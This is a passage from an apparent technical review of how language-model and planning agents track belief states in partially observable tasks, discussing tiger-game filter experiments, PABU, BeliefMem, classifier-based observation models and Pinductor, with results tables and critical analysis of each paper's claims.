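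The gain may be smaller than it appears in the table. When Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the same filter agent on another set of 25 games, it chose the correct door in only 21 and lost 9.2 on average. An agent that always waits for a lead of two would do that badly less than 1% of the time, so GPT-4o probably opened some doors too soon even though it was given the correct probabilities.

In a variation on the experiment, the program stopped taking the sounds into account, so the belief it displayed stayed at 50% for each side. The agent then kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 games, which is clear evidence that its actions depended on the belief it was shown.

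The second task was a simulated computer network with six machines, each either vulnerable or protected, which makes 64 hidden states. The filter did not clearly increase reward here. The agent that wrote its own belief had the highest average reward (7.9, against −2.8 with the filter), but the uncertainty was too large to rank the agents. The written beliefs were also slightly more accurate than the filter's.

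This task let Chattopadhayay and Halder check their criterion by comparing the agents' choices after 24 pairs of histories that lead to the same belief. The agent with written beliefs was less consistent than the one with the filter. The agent that saw only the latest observation was the most consistent, because little of what it saw could differ between the two histories in a pair. An agent that acts on a belief must be consistent, but other agents can be too, so consistency is poor evidence that an agent acts on a belief.

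Chattopadhayay and Halder also prove that a language model that sees only the filter's output has the same expected reward as the corresponding policy in the belief MDP. This guarantees only that the model is some policy on beliefs, and it would also hold for a model that opened doors at random. They nevertheless describe the result as inheriting the optimality guarantees of POMDP theory.

#### Beliefs without probabilities

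The Belief-State Engine needs a complete list of hidden states and their probabilities, which nobody has for most tasks people give to language-model agents. Other designs keep a compact summary without a probability distribution over hidden states.

Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) introduced PABU, which replaces the transcript with a short record containing the user's request, the current stage of the task, the actions already tried at that stage, the actions now available and a few saved observations. At each step, the language model's output specifies whether to keep the latest observation, how far the task has progressed and which action to take. The record includes failed attempts because an agent that knew only its stage might keep trying the same locked drawer.

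The record is a belief state only in a loose sense, since Jiang and colleagues say it isn't a probabilistic estimate of the hidden state. A language model fine-tuned to use it completed 81.0% of tasks across eight environments in the AgentGym benchmark, which the paper reports as a 23.9% improvement on the best earlier models that used full transcripts. The average number of steps fell from 13.0 to 9.5.

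Some of this improvement may come from the training rather than the record. Jiang and colleagues started from the same successful examples as the earlier work, but replaced actions that didn't advance the task with the next one that did. A model trained on full transcripts with the same replacements would be a fairer comparison. However, they report that performance fell when they removed either the progress estimate or the selective saving.

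*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with what an agent remembers from one task to the next. Suppose an online service fails to respond several times. An ordinary memory stores "the service is broken", so the agent stops using the service and never finds out that it was only busy. The agent in the example that never listened at the other door had the same problem. The paper's system, BeliefMem, stores both explanations with a confidence for each.

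When new evidence supports a conclusion, confidence in that conclusion rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), where d is the language model's own estimate of the strength of the evidence. With p and d both 0.7, the new confidence is 0.91. If the evidence supports a rival conclusion instead, confidence in the original conclusion drops to 0.25, whatever it was before.

These rules differ from the Bayes filter. The formula treats every report as independent, so ten failures caused by one outage count as ten pieces of evidence. The drop to 0.25 also discards the weight of all earlier evidence. Suppose the tiger stays put and the system records three sounds from the left, then one from the right. The correct belief in "left" would be 0.97, but BeliefMem would give "left" 0.25 and enter "right" with at least 0.7. Reacting this sharply makes more sense for things that change, such as a user's preferences.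 Liao and colleagues state that the stored numbers are confidence scores for ranking, not calibrated probabilities.

In ALFWorld, the agent using Qwen3-Next-80B succeeded in 22.4% of tasks without a memory, 54.0% with the best rival memory and 58.7% with the full version of BeliefMem. A version of BeliefMem built from half the available experience reached 59.9%. On questions about long conversations, GPT-4o's average score for overlap with the correct answers was 42.9 with BeliefMem and 39.7 with the next best system.

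Liao and colleagues also tested their system with single conclusions in place of uncertain ones, and its success rate in ALFWorld fell to 28.7%. This drop overstates the value of storing uncertainty, because the best competing system also stores single conclusions and reached 54.0%. The gap of about six points between the two complete systems is a better estimate of that value, although they differ in other ways too.

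### Where the observation model comes from

An explicit filter needs an observation model, and for a camera nobody can write one down. It would have to give the probability of every possible image of, say, a red traffic light. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, use an image classifier instead. A classifier answers the opposite question, giving the probability f(s|o) of each state for a given image. Bayes' rule turns one into the other:

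O(o|s) = f(s|o) P(o) / P(s)

P(o) is the same for every state, so it cancels when the agent rescales its belief to add up to 1. If the classifier's prior gives every state the same probability, P(s) cancels too. The agent can then multiply its predicted belief directly by the classifier's output. Schäfers and colleagues prove that this gives the same result as the standard update if the classifier's probabilities are exact.

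The condition on P(s) is easy to violate. In the earlier example of 100 glances into a flat mirror, 30 were of close cars, and a small image meant a close car 8% of the time. A classifier trained on those glances would output 0.08 for a small image. If a driver started with a probability of 0.3 for a close car, multiplied it by that output and normalized, the rarity of close cars would count twice, and the result would be 3.5%. A classifier trained on equal numbers of close and far cars would output 0.17, and the same calculation would give the correct 8%.

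Schäfers and colleagues tested the method on an intersection with a traffic light, a grid of cells marked by photographs of flowers, and a frozen lake in two sizes. They gave the planner the rules of each environment. The table shows the average discounted reward.

| Method | Intersection | Flowers | Small lake | Large lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier inside the belief update | −3.57 | 56.6 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
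| Latest classifier output used as the whole belief | −3.41 | 45.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| DQN, a network that learns to act from images | −6.35 | 34.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Planner that ignores the images | −15.4 | 24.3 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Planner that knows what each image shows | −3.32 | 57.8 | 0.64 | 0.31 |

The belief update made the largest difference on the flower task, where the classifier was least accurate. An agent that remembers where it was and how it moved can correct for a misread photograph. On the other tasks, the latest image was enough to act on.

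#### When the classifier is wrong

Schäfers and colleagues also added visual noise to some of the images. Their method still worked well with the flowers and on the lakes, but it got much worse at the intersection because the classifier often gave confident wrong answers for noisy images. If it gives the wrong colour a probability of 0.99, that single image shifts the belief more than two of the tiger's sounds would.

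Two versions of the agent used the classifier's uncertainty as a safeguard. One ignored an image when the uncertainty was too high, and the other gave it less weight. Neither can catch a wrong answer that the classifier gives with confidence. The safeguards could also make the agent perform worse. On the flower images, the agent did best with no uncertainty check, probably because an unsure classifier had still narrowed the answer down to a few flowers, and ignoring the image threw that information away.

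#### When a language model writes the model

In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the whole POMDP as a computer program. The model received a description of the task, ten recorded attempts and a list of what a state consists of, such as the agent's position and what it carries, but not the hidden states themselves. The method, called Pinductor, runs a particle filter with each candidate program and scores how closely the program's predicted observations match the real ones. The language model then revises the program based on the program's worst errors.

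Pinductor, using Qwen 3.6 Plus, did about as well on five small grid worlds as an earlier method that had access to the hidden states after each attempt. Its beliefs also assigned increasing probability to the true state as an episode went on. The belief is an explicit part of the program, so the reading test is trivial here. This result shows that the updates were also useful.

It did worse in a game of stacking blocks, in which the agent sees only the stack in front of it:

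| Source of the model | Average reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, with access to hidden states | 0.35 | 100% |
| True model, with Pinductor's filter and planner | 0.26 | 97% |
| Pinductor | 0.16 | 60% |

Six and colleagues traced the gap between the last two rows to a single rule in the transition model, which specifies what the gripper does at the end of the row. The ten recorded attempts fitted more than one version of this rule, and playing more games didn't reliably correct a wrong choice. A score based on observations can't distinguish two programs that predict the same observations.

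Chance also played a large part. When the researchers sent the language model the same request 50 times, it wrote a fully correct model of the game 36% of the time. Two agents that start from the same data may therefore end up with different assumptions about the world.

### Explicit or learned beliefs?

The strongest evidence for explicit beliefs comes from Six and colleagues. In three of their grid worlds, a language model that chose actions directly from the history earned almost no reward under partial observability. In two of those worlds, Pinductor won 83% and 80% of games. The language model's general knowledge alone can't explain this, because a program written in one attempt, without Pinductor's scoring and revision, won only 8% and 5%.

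An explicit belief also makes mistakes easier to find. Six and colleagues could identify the faulty rule because it was a line in a program. Wang and colleagues had to infer their agents' mistakes from answers to added questions, and still couldn't tell which part of the update had failed. An explicit filter also handles new information that a trained network may never have needed.

The main argument for leaving beliefs to the network is that tracking them explicitly requires someone to specify the states. Pinductor received a list of what a state consists of, and the Belief-State Engine received the complete model. PABU and BeliefMem need no such list and improved results on broader tasks, although neither computes a proper posterior. Shai and colleagues found that a network trained to predict can also form accurate beliefs without any instruction, at least when its data come from one simple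 process.

Experience can also make up for the lack of an explicit model. After 1,000 episodes of practice, DreamerV3, a neural network that learns its own internal model of the world, did about as well on most of Six and colleagues' tasks as Pinductor did with only three episodes, and it did better on two. An explicit model is therefore most valuable where practice is slow or dangerous, which is also where a wrong rule in the model would do the most damage.

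For language-model agents, the most direct comparison would test the same model on the same games with either the full transcript or the filter's belief. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned this comparison, but their budget ran out before they could include an agent that reads its whole history. Their results show that GPT-4o plays the tiger game better with a filter than with one sound, but not how well it would have played by reading all the sounds itself.
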